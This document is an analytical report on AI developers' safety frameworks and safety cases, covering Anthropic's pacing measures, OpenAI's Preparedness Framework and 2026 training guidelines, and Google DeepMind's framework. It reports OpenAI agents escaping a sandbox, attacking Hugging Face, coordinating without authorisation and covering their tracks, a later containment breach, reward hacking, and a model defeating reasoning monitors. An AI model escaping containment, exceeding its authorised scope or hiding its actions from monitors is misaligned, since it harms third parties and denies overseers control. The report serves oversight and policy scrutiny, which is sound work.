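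The first concrete measures came with Amodei's essay on 30 November. Anthropic had postponed pre-training its next model from November to January. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* reports that the delay will last at least six weeks, and that the company will extend it if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. Amodei said that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the decision. Anthropic had also held back the full internal deployment of one frontier model and recently paused the general release of new ones.

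Anthropic used the delay to move staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that dozens of technical employees had already moved and that more than 100 others, including senior team leaders, were following. Anthropic also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Amodei called six weeks substantial in an industry where a few months often separate the leading American companies.

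The other measure is a waiting period. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research to improve the capabilities of later models. This is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors, which then do the same. Amodei himself recommended 60 to 90 days, but said that even a short wait would stop a new model from immediately starting on its successor, and that Anthropic might lengthen the wait over time. Business Standard described the period as experimental and noted that it does not bind other companies.

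These steps satisfy the last of the five tests better than anything in version 3.0, since Anthropic delayed a valuable project for safety without waiting for its rivals. They largely fail to address the other four. The delay ends when Anthropic is satisfied, which is harder to check than the red lines of 2023 would have been. Amodei had written that he believes AI can be built safely and that Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz found no explanation of why Amodei believes this or how the company would discover in time that he was wrong, and wished that he would "make a much better safety case".

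Amodei presented the measures as voluntary first steps that he hoped to formalise over time. He wanted them to lead to legislation with mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and limits on self-improvement. Version 3.4 of the policy, which was in force when Anthropic declared the threshold met, contains neither the waiting period nor a rule that would have required the delay.

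## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and its safety case guidelines for training

OpenAI also took safety measures in 2026 that went beyond its written policy, the Preparedness Framework, which it published in December 2023 and rewrote in April 2025. In July 2026 its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke out of a test and attacked other organisations, and OpenAI halted parts of its training. In September it published guidelines for writing safety cases before certain training runs, and in November it said it had introduced safety cases. Those who defended safety frameworks in 2023 hoped for this kind of growth, but it matters little unless the new documents function as safety cases.

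### The rules of December 2023

Under its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI tracked four kinds of danger: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and model autonomy, meaning a model's ability to survive, copy itself or do AI research without human help. It graded each model low, medium, high or critical in every category, both without protections (the "pre-mitigation" score) and with them (the "post-mitigation" score).

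The two main rules depended on the second score. OpenAI would release a model only if it scored medium or below, and would develop it further only if it scored high or below. A model that was dangerous without protections could therefore still be released if the protections lowered its score enough, and OpenAI suggested that limiting access to trusted users might do this. In February 2025, OpenAI (2025) restated both rules in an update on its voluntary commitments for the Paris AI summit.

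OpenAI also worked through a hypothetical case that resembles what happened in 2026. In it, OpenAI staff discover a better prompting technique and forecast that cyber risk will become critical within six months, when a new model finishes training. The forecast alone obliges OpenAI to stop training that model until protections can keep the risk at high or below. An outside audit then confirms that the protections are sufficient, assuming OpenAI can find qualified auditors. For a model at the critical level, OpenAI also wanted reliable evidence that the model would not start critical-level tasks unless explicitly told to.

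Several parts of the document partly addressed the complaints simeon_c had made two months earlier. OpenAI promised to keep searching for dangers it had not yet thought of, report monthly to its leadership and board, have its test results independently audited and run a safety drill at least once a year. Staff had to present evidence both for and against any change they proposed to the framework. But OpenAI defined a catastrophe only by its size, as hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or the death or severe harm of many people. It set no limit on the acceptable probability of a catastrophe, and it called its thresholds speculative.

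### What changed in April 2025

The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), kept the general scheme and changed most of the rules.

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Levels | Low, medium, high, critical | High and Critical |
| Tracked dangers | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; model autonomy | Cyberattacks; biological and chemical weapons; AI self-improvement |
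| Condition for release | A score of medium or below with protections in place | For a High model, safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| Condition for further development | A score of high or below with protections in place | For a Critical model, sufficient safeguards during development, and a halt until OpenAI has specified what they must achieve |
| Outside checks | Independent audits of test results, at intervals set by an internal advisory group or on request | Outside tests if OpenAI thinks a release warrants them and they are available and feasible |
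| Safety drills | At least yearly | Lower priority, in favour of continuous attacks on its own safeguards |

OpenAI said that it removed the low and medium levels because it did not use them in practice. However, medium had been the highest level at which a model could be released, so release would now depend on a judgement instead of a grade. The technical reason for this change was that testers had been repeating the same capability tests on the model with its safeguards in place, an approach OpenAI now called flawed. A model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests will score badly on these tests even if a determined attacker could get past the refusals, so a low score is weak evidence that the safeguards work. OpenAI decided to assess each safeguard separately instead.

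OpenAI would set out the results in a Safeguards Report. The report lists the ways severe harm could occur, matches each to the safeguards against it, gives evidence of how well the safeguards work, estimates the remaining risk and notes any limitations. To show that malicious users cannot cause a catastrophe, OpenAI might claim that they cannot get dangerous help from the model, that monitoring would catch them in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. For harm that a model causes on its own, OpenAI might claim that the model cannot act alone for long enough, that it reliably follows human values and instructions, that oversight would stop it, or that it lacks the permissions it would need. For each claim, the framework suggests safeguards and ways to test them, such as hiring attackers and counting how often they succeed.

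This is close to a safety case as Buhl and colleagues describe it, with claims, reasons and evidence tied to a particular release. OpenAI acknowledged that the reports parallel those in Anthropic's policy. The top-level claim is the weak point because OpenAI never stated how small a risk must be to count as sufficiently minimised, so two reviewers could agree on every fact in a report and still disagree about whether the model passes. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the 2025 version, makes the related complaint that the framework is not much of a commitment because it leaves the level of assurance open.

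OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the reports and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership appoints the group's members, makes the final decision and may decide without the group. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them. The arrangement was largely the same in 2023.

Some thresholds became more precise. A model is Critical for self-improvement if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it makes possible a generational improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained over several months. Anthropic's threshold for automated research, a doubling of the pace of progress, is much lower. Because OpenAI fixed 2024 as the baseline, it does not have to estimate how fast progress would be without AI. It also lowered one of the bars for Critical cyber ability, from finding and exploiting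 unknown flaws of every severity "across all software projects" in 2023 to doing so in many well-defended critical systems in 2025.

### Persuasion and fine-tuned models

OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. In 2023 it had defined the critical level as the ability to convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest, and described such a model as a powerful weapon for controlling states and interfering with democracy. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, wrote that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI said persuasion did not fit because the framework now covered only severe harm, meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It would instead address persuasion through its rules on political uses of its products, its investigations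 of misuse and its support for laws on labelling AI content.

Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, was not convinced by this argument. He accepted that society has to do much of the work against manipulation but did not think this excused OpenAI from doing its part. He also asked o3, an OpenAI model, which recommended bringing persuasion back at least as a research category, the framework's label for dangers that OpenAI studies but does not yet tie to safeguards. A model's opinion is weak evidence about policy, but the suggestion was reasonable. OpenAI had given that status to nuclear and radiological weapons, models that deliberately underperform on tests, and models that undermine their own safeguards. It could have kept studying extreme persuasion in the same way without claiming to know how to measure it.

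Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticised the company for dropping tests on fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning is additional training on a narrow set of examples, and an attacker can use it to improve a model's dangerous skills. In 2023 OpenAI promised to test versions of each model that it had fine-tuned for the particular misuse being tested. In 2025 it promised to test a version that rarely refuses requests, with the best available supporting software, and mentioned fine-tuning as a step to take if it planned to release a model's weights.

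OpenAI therefore narrowed the requirement rather than dropping it. It reasons that tests should match the access an attacker would have, and someone who can only send messages to a model cannot retrain it. If OpenAI later lets customers fine-tune a model, that change calls for a new assessment. But a thief who stole the weights could retrain the model, and fine-tuning also helps testers find out what a model can do. Adler's criticism is strongest on disclosure. The list of changes at the end of the 2025 framework has an entry promising "more detail" on how OpenAI draws out a model's abilities, but the list omits the change from a standing promise to a conditional one.

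### Rivals with weaker safeguards

The 2025 revision also lets OpenAI loosen its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI argues that such a release raises the risk to everyone, so its own safeguards prevent less harm. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it would first have to confirm rigorously that the situation had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Its safeguards would still have to be more protective than the other developer's.

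These conditions are stricter than those in the "white knight clause" that simeon_c criticised, because OpenAI could not go below its competitor's standard or act in secret. But they still allow standards to slide, because two companies that each believe they are slightly more careful than the other can relax their standards in turn, and because OpenAI judges for itself whether the overall risk has risen.

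When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether the safeguards for any release are sufficient, it considers, among other factors, the baseline risk from other companies' models. OpenAI did not commit to acknowledging this publicly, so competition could influence an ordinary approval without anyone outside the company knowing.

### From High to Critical

OpenAI first used the new High level in July 2025, for biological and chemical risk from ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can operate a computer for its user. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, as High for cyber risk. Both designations were precautionary, like Anthropic's use of the ASL-3 Standard for Claude Opus 4. When OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to meet new legal requirements, it said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation"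 of its approach to the most serious risks.

OpenAI had not worked out what safeguards the Critical level would need. Under the 2025 framework, the company was to halt development until it had specified them. OpenAI wrote that it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before it had one.

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI determined that Astra, then unreleased, might have Critical cyber abilities. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that OpenAI paused internal activities involving Astra until they met stricter security controls. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. AFP reported that OpenAI began releasing the model to selected customers two days later.

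### The July attack and the August pauses

Before the August determination, OpenAI had two warnings about how its models behaved inside the company. One came from limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the model failed in ways that the company's pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access.

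The other was much more serious. In July, OpenAI's agents got out of the closed environment where the company was testing them and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and software. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that over the summer the agents hacked into companies, communicated with each other without authorisation and tried to cover their tracks. Nobody had told them to. OpenAI let two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine internal records of the Hugging Face attack.

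OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models on research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed each type of work to decide whether it could safely resume. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a further slowdown. The company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model tries tasks and receives a reward for doing them well. OpenAI was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it gathered evidence from smaller ones, and restarted that run on 28 August.

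OpenAI extended its monitoring during the pause. Detectors now inspect a model's internal activity at every step and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. The company estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, a large voluntary expense that a competitor without monitoring would not have.

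### Whether Astra had the required safeguards

The 2025 framework calls for extra safeguards during the development of any model that has reached the Critical level or that OpenAI forecasts will reach it. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), from the same day, says more simply that Critical models need sufficient safeguards before the company can develop them further.

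OpenAI's account suggests that much of this protection was missing before August. The company had concentrated its monitoring on internal use of frontier models and on frontier reinforcement learning, and had not monitored every training run that used tools. On 18 August, eleven days after the determination about Astra, some of the model's training and testing met the new security requirements, but OpenAI said a "significant number" of workloads were still on hold because they did not. OpenAI already had a model that might need the standard for Critical models while it was writing that standard.

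Whether this broke the framework's rules depends on when OpenAI could have forecast Astra's abilities. If August brought the first real evidence, the company acted promptly and stopped the work it could not protect. But if it should have seen the result coming, it kept training for some time without the safeguards it had promised. The 2023 example addressed this situation by making a six-month forecast enough to stop a run. OpenAI has not said publicly when it first forecast that Astra would reach Critical, so outsiders cannot tell whether it broke the rules.

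A New York Times investigation, which appeared in DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, makes the less favourable reading more plausible. Months before the agents broke out, two employees warned executives that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time, and the employees said no additional security followed. The newspaper saw the messages but did not name the employees. An OpenAI spokesman said the company takes security concerns seriously, continues to improve its practices and recognises "a need to move faster". The report does not say that the emails concerned Astra, but they show executives putting a release date ahead of a safety concern, which frameworks are meant to prevent.

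OpenAI did worse on a second promise. It had expected to update the framework before it had a Critical model, but on 18 August it was still saying that it would "evolve" the framework, and two weeks later it declared Astra Critical. The monitoring and isolation rules it had described in the meantime may amount to the missing standard in substance, but OpenAI published them in a company post, which it can change without following the framework's procedure for amendments.

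Some later measures did apply to Astra specifically. In a policy statement, OpenAI said it had begun monitoring the model's full sequences of actions, including its written reasoning, and required a test of its alignment, meaning whether it does what people intend, before wider use inside the company. OpenAI also promised to slow or stop work on systems that it cannot sufficiently safeguard.

### The September failure and GPT-6.1 Astra

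On 20 September a model in training got past the barriers around it and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese technology news report on the company's later account. The failure happened after the hardening work of August, which had therefore left at least one gap.

The monitoring worked better than the barriers. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system flagged the September breach within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. OpenAI also replayed the records of the July attack through the new system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents had escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The September result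 is stronger evidence because nobody had staged that breach, whereas OpenAI had strengthened the system in response to the July attack before testing it on the same attack.

OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor model it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Holding the model back meets the fifth test, that a decision should depend on the result, more clearly than the pauses in July and September do, because OpenAI acted on what it found before release and not in response to an accident.

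### The September guidelines

On 28 September, while training of its most capable models was still paused, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, these would be safety cases, which it defined in much the same way as safety engineers do. It called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said that AI developers would find it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings unexpected complexity. OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify the practices.

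The guidelines address three kinds of technical safeguard. Under alignment, developers should keep training from rewarding bad behaviour. If a model finds a way to collect the reward without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking, it learns to cheat. OpenAI recommends that AI agents and people check training tasks for loopholes, and that developers adjust the automated graders to penalise exploits. Developers should also track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, since it may behave better in tests than elsewhere, and set a level at which the training run may not continue. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, because a model rewarded for reasoning that looks good may learn to hide what it is doing, which would make the reasoning less useful to monitors.

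Containment means keeping the model inside its test environment. OpenAI asks developers to secure the sandboxes (the closed environments where models run), the computers that host them, and every service a model could reach during training. Developers should test these defences by having versions of the model in training attack them, after checking that this is safe. They should also store records of what agents do in a form that nobody can alter, as a precaution against agents covering their tracks, which some had tried to do over the summer.

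For monitoring, the guidelines favour a system that misses as few known kinds of bad behaviour as possible, even if that means more false alarms. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, the run should pause automatically. This is stronger than OpenAI's August rule, which relied on staff to stop the activity.

The guidelines also cover what to do after a serious failure. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for a Chinese financial news site, researchers should look for the cause by experiment, for example by removing one element of the training to see whether the behaviour still appears. Staff should receive regular updates and be able to request the original records. Developers should notify affected outsiders as soon as possible, and publish the findings and their improvements when the investigation ends.

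### Who checks a training safety case

The review arrangements are the most interesting part because they provide a critic, which Haddon-Cave found was too often missing in the Nimrod case. Once the team has written its safety case, a colleague looks for holes in the argument, estimates the risk separately, and writes a "dissenting report" to which the training team has to respond. The guidelines do not make clear whether the colleague must come from another team, and a critic who depends on the same manager for promotion may hold back.

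The case then goes to several senior leaders, including the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. Under the 2025 framework, the Safety Advisory Group could only recommend and OpenAI's leadership could overrule it, so a head of safety with a veto would have considerably more power. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, the leaders responsible for a run should also answer for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and the company should consider this in their performance reviews. The safety case should be open to internal bodies such as the board's Safety and Security Committee, and auditors should have enough access to verify it. If someone discovers a problem that invalidates the case, such as a new security flaw, the company should be ready to pause every run that relies on it.

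The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning runs, not the use of a model inside the company or its release to the public. The July attack happened during testing, so a safety case for a training run would have helped only indirectly, through the sandboxes and monitoring that training and testing share. The guidelines also do not set an acceptable level of risk, a gap that simeon_c identified in the first frameworks. A team that followed all of them would still have to decide on its own how much risk to accept. OpenAI called the guidelines recommendations, so a company that departs from them has not broken a commitment. OpenAI said that it was putting them into practice internally and expected to revise them.

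### The claim that safety cases are in use

OpenAI had previously presented safety cases as an aspiration, but on 18 November it wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), "We've introduced new processes such as safety cases". It said that these processes slow its releases but give it more confidence to proceed. It described three stages (research, use by its own staff and public release), with a safety review before a model advances to the next stage. During research, it now trains frontier models without live internet access and regularly has teams of its strongest models try to break out. It also built a central control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction.

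This is a plausible account of a company that has changed how it works, but it is not a safety case. It is unclear whether OpenAI has published one, so readers cannot see what level of risk a case accepts, what reasons it gives or what contrary evidence it includes. The September guidelines are unlikely to change this, since the duty to publish that they describe concerns the findings of incident investigations. It is also unclear whether the framework to codify the practices or the revised Preparedness Framework promised in August has appeared. Until they do, outsiders must take the company's word that the cases exist and meet any standard.

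The November statement also commits OpenAI to review less firmly than the guidelines do. OpenAI wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the Safety and Security Committee. In 2025 it had made the advisory group responsible for assessing the safeguards for every release under the framework. The new wording may be informal, and it covers decisions during research, which the 2025 rules mostly did not. The statement does not mention the veto for each senior leader, the strongest of the September proposals, so it does not confirm that the veto is in force.

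Outsiders have gained some access. On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to follow Anthropic in giving independent evaluators more access. A few weeks later, the company dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom had helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI said that they had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information. They disputed this and said that the company had punished them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. On 9 October OpenAI said that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The dispute over the dismissals is unresolved, but they could discourage the frank contact between staff and assessors that a good challenge needs. Mint's *The Signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers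 their jobs* reports that METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share from an earlier pilot.

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study the behaviour or inner workings of AI models. Apollo's assignment comes closest to testing a safety argument. A team of six will spend four months examining four claims that are specific enough to be disproved: that training did not give models a reason to subvert their developers, that strong tests do not bring out subversion, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

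In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements and the choice of partners but argued that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge because the assessors will not have the same access as employees. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the redactions limit its conclusions. OpenAI described the assessors' work as "complementing our safety cases", which suggests external testing of models and safeguards alongside the written cases. The description does not mention external review, in which the assessors would judge the cases themselves.

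OpenAI has also begun asking the whole industry for something similar. Hours after Amodei's essay on 30 November, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed common standards that would require developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models passed each set capability limit. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report on the proposal, notes that they left open who would enforce the limits and what governments should do. The first limit would depend on how well people can still monitor a model. OpenAI wants to measure progress towards the limits partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next part of a text, and it released its own models' scores to start the discussion. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that these scores are hard to compare between companies and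 miss improvements that come from step-by-step reasoning. The published figures come from OpenAI's internal code, and nobody outside the company can verify them.

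## Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and the Seoul commitments

Google DeepMind made a safety case a condition of release in February 2025, nearly twenty months before OpenAI recommended safety cases for training runs. It does not appear to have published a safety case under that rule for any model, and the framework does not require it to. Outsiders can therefore read the rule and Google's reports on its models, but not the safety cases themselves.

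### From an option to a requirement

Version 1.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published on 17 May 2024, set capability thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research. Google planned to run "early warning evaluations", tests that warn before a model reaches one of these levels, after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. If a warning came before the safeguards were ready, Google would pause deployment or development, or add measures such as more precise tests.

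The term "safety case" appeared in a table of four possible levels of protection. At the second-highest level, Google would first fix a limit on the number of incidents, as in a nuclear safety case, and then use a safety case to set a target for safeguards that would keep incidents below that limit. It would release the model only after a red team, testers who attack the system, had shown that the safeguards met the target. But Google called the options illustrative and had not yet decided which capability levels would need which protections.

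A forum post, *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, complained that the framework often used the word "aim" and never "commit", and that no test result triggered a particular safeguard. The promise to pause work came closest to a commitment, although Google could also meet it by running better tests. In its announcement, Google DeepMind (2024) called the framework exploratory and said it aimed to implement it fully by early 2025.

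Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), dated 4 February, turned the option of a safety case into a requirement for every model that reached a critical level for misuse, a category that then included AI research. Google defined a safety case as "an assessable argument" showing how it had minimised the severe risks to an appropriate level. Staff would develop, test and revise the safeguards and the case together, and a corporate governance body had to find the case adequate before general release. Google dropped the incident target in exchange for the wider scope, so the governance body had no figure against which to judge whether a case was adequate.

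| Version | Role of the safety case | Deployments that need one | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, May 2024 | Illustrative option, tied to no capability level | None specified | Not stated |
| 2.0, February 2025 | Required at critical levels for misuse | Public release without significant restrictions on users | An unnamed corporate governance body |
| 3.0, September 2025 | Required at critical levels for misuse and for AI research | All external releases; for AI research levels, large-scale internal use too | An unnamed governance function |
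| 3.1, April 2026 | Supplement to a broader assessment of the remaining risk | All external releases; for AI research levels, high-risk internal use too | An unnamed governance function |

The extension to internal use in version 3.0 was the most valuable of these changes. A model that speeds up AI research can do much of its harm before any customer sees it, and under version 2.0 Google could have deployed such a model across the company without a safety case. Version 3.1 replaced "large scale" with "high-risk" internal deployment, which covers uses such as automating AI research or building the company's security systems. This is arguably a better test, because a small group of agents with access to security systems could be more dangerous than a coding assistant used by a thousand engineers.

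### What a case must show

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (22 September 2025) gives the fullest account of what a safety case contains. The case has to show that safeguards have reduced the added likelihood of severe harm to an acceptable level. It may cover how well the safeguards resist attack, how likely and how damaging their failure would be, whether later improvements might make the model more dangerous, how widely Google will release it, and how often people have attempted this kind of misuse.

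For misuse, Google may also factor other companies' releases into the case. If a rival's public model has reached the same critical level with weaker safeguards, Google may argue that its own release adds little risk. Like OpenAI's allowance, this allows standards to fall. Google does not list this factor for AI research levels, where it considers the model's tendencies instead.

Google never put a number on "acceptable", so simeon_c's 2023 complaint applies here too. One of the thresholds also became less precise. In 2024, the example for Google's lower AI research level was a threefold increase in the pace of algorithmic progress. In February 2025, the example was a doubling of the rate of AI progress from 2020 to 2024. Since September 2025, the level has required only that progress accelerate "substantially" from historical rates. Reviewers could now disagree in good faith about whether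 a model had reached the level and therefore needed a safety case.

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dated 17 April, makes the safety case a supplement to a "residual risk assessment", an estimate of the risk left after safeguards. Google made this change as it introduced Tracked Capability Levels, lower thresholds for significant but not severe harm, which require the assessment but no safety case. A lighter process for smaller risks is reasonable. It is less clear what the safety case now adds at the critical levels, because the glossary lists much the same considerations for it as the framework lists for the assessment.

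### Who approves it, and what can go ahead without it

Version 2.0 named three internal bodies, the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council and the Trust & Compliance Council, as examples of who might approve Google's response when a model triggered an alert. It did not specify which of them would judge a safety case. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 name no council, and in the governance section added in 2026 Google states only that it has clearly defined and allocated responsibilities. No version requires a critic from outside the team or external review of the safety case. Google may consult outside experts on how close a model is to a threshold, but that is a separate question from whether the argument for releasing the model is sound.

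Google also requires a safety case only for deployment, so it can keep training a model that has reached a critical level without one. Its rules require security measures for further development, but Google may accept a lower level of security than it recommends if it judges its protection adequate, for example because it matches what others apply to similar models. Google also weakened its explicit statement about pausing development. In 2024 it wrote that it "would" put work on hold or add protocols. In February 2025 it wrote that its response "may" include a hold, and later versions omit the statement. By contrast, OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines cover training but not release.

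Google has moved furthest from its original plan on safety cases about a model's own behaviour. In February 2025 it wrote that developers should prepare a safety case addressing deceptive alignment, its term for AI systems deliberately undermining human control. The case would argue either that the model lacked the ability to do this or that an automated monitor would catch it. The second argument would rely on a "control evaluation", in which testers check whether the safeguards would hold against a model trying to defeat them. Google also defined a second capability level, at which monitoring would no longer be enough. By April 2026 it had turned the first level into a Tracked Capability Level, which requires periodic risk assessments but no safety case, and had dropped the second from the framework.

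Google has published an example of such an argument, a 2025 research paper on stealth and situational awareness that the framework cites, but it is unclear whether Google used the paper in any decision to release a model.

### What Google published about its models

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, seven weeks after adopting the safety case rule. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a paper arguing for regulation, points out that the model came without a model card (a summary of a model's abilities, limits and test results), although Google had committed to reporting such things publicly. Google said it considered the release experimental and published a short card some weeks later. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its international commitments.

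Google did not break the safety case rule here, because by its own assessment the model had not reached a critical level. Even if it had, the rule then covered only general availability, so an experimental release would have been exempt. Version 3.0 closed most of that gap by covering all external releases. The dispute still matters, because a company that is slow to publish test results gives outsiders little reason to assume that its unpublished arguments are thorough.

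Later documentation is much fuller. Google's *Frontier safety* page now links to reports, including one for Gemini 3 Pro, that the company says contain the full results of its evaluations and its plans for safeguards. The most informative report is for Gemini 4 Argon, which Google announced on 30 September 2026. According to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon*, Google first limited access to trusted cybersecurity partners because of the model's abilities in that field, and was still adjusting its safeguards before a wider release.

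Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon* quotes the main finding of the 217-page safety report that followed in October. Google could not rule out that Argon, without safeguards, was approaching the critical levels for cyberattacks and biological weapons, and the tracked level for stealth and situational awareness.

The word "approaching" makes it hard to tell whether Google's rule applied. A model that comes close to a critical level triggers an alert and a response plan, while one that reaches it needs a safety case. Google's framework does not specify which applies when the company cannot tell whether a model has reached the level. Anthropic applied its stronger standard to Claude Opus 4 because of the same kind of doubt. Google did add safeguards for Argon, but its wording does not show that anyone wrote a safety case or that the governance function approved one.

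Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) contains much of the material for a safety case. Its chapters on weapons and cyberattacks start with threat models, then present capability tests and independent external testing, and end with a conclusion. Another chapter reports tests of how well the safeguards cover dangerous requests and resist jailbreaks. The assessment of loss of control sets out its scope and key assumptions, which an independent critic would want to challenge first. None of the headings in these chapters mentions a safety case. Google also reported no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, a month before Anthropic declared that its own threshold for such acceleration had been met.

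Mowshowitz welcomed the report's length but was frustrated that he often could not tell what a score meant. For example, Google reported that red-team results "satisfied required launch thresholds". He also accused Google of choosing which older Gemini model to compare with Argon for each measure so that Argon always came out ahead. Selective comparison is a weakness under the third of the five tests, which requires counter-evidence. The report does include some counter-evidence: Argon recognises much more often than earlier models did that it is being tested, and it can often defeat monitoring of its written reasoning when it has a motive to, though it then performs worse on hard tasks.

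That last result is directly relevant to the level that Google removed in April, at which monitoring a model's reasoning would no longer be enough. It does not show that Argon has reached that level, and Google also uses other defences. But under version 2.0, a safety case would have had to address whether the argument from monitoring still held given this result.

### The promise at Seoul

Four days after Google published version 1.0 of its framework, 16 companies, including Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an AI summit in Seoul. Each agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless reduced, explain how the company would keep risks below those thresholds, and describe what the company would do if it could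 not. In the extreme case, the signatories promised not to develop or deploy the model. They also promised to be open about how they carried out the commitments, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the public benefit.

The commitments called for limits on risk, and in that respect were closer to simeon_c's position than the companies' own policies were, though they did not call for safety cases. The three leading developers mostly responded with capability thresholds, which set no limits on risk. The companies also chose their own thresholds and judged for themselves whether they had met them.

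The Seoul commitments worked fairly well as a deadline. Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025) noted that Google issued version 2.0 the week before the Paris summit, and METR's (2025) March list of published frameworks included Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere, Naver and G42. The promise not to develop a model had less effect on Google's text, which by September 2025 no longer mentioned holding back development.

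Meta met the deadline with a Frontier AI Framework covering cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. It promised to stop developing a model that would uniquely enable a catastrophic scenario and could not be made safe enough, and to withhold one that would provide significant help towards such a scenario. These are if-then commitments, and stopping development is a firm response. However, a model may not count as "uniquely" enabling a scenario simply because other tools offer the same help. Meta's framework does not require a safety case. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), part of an assessment of AI developers by a group that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, dates version 1.1 of the framework to 14 July 2025.

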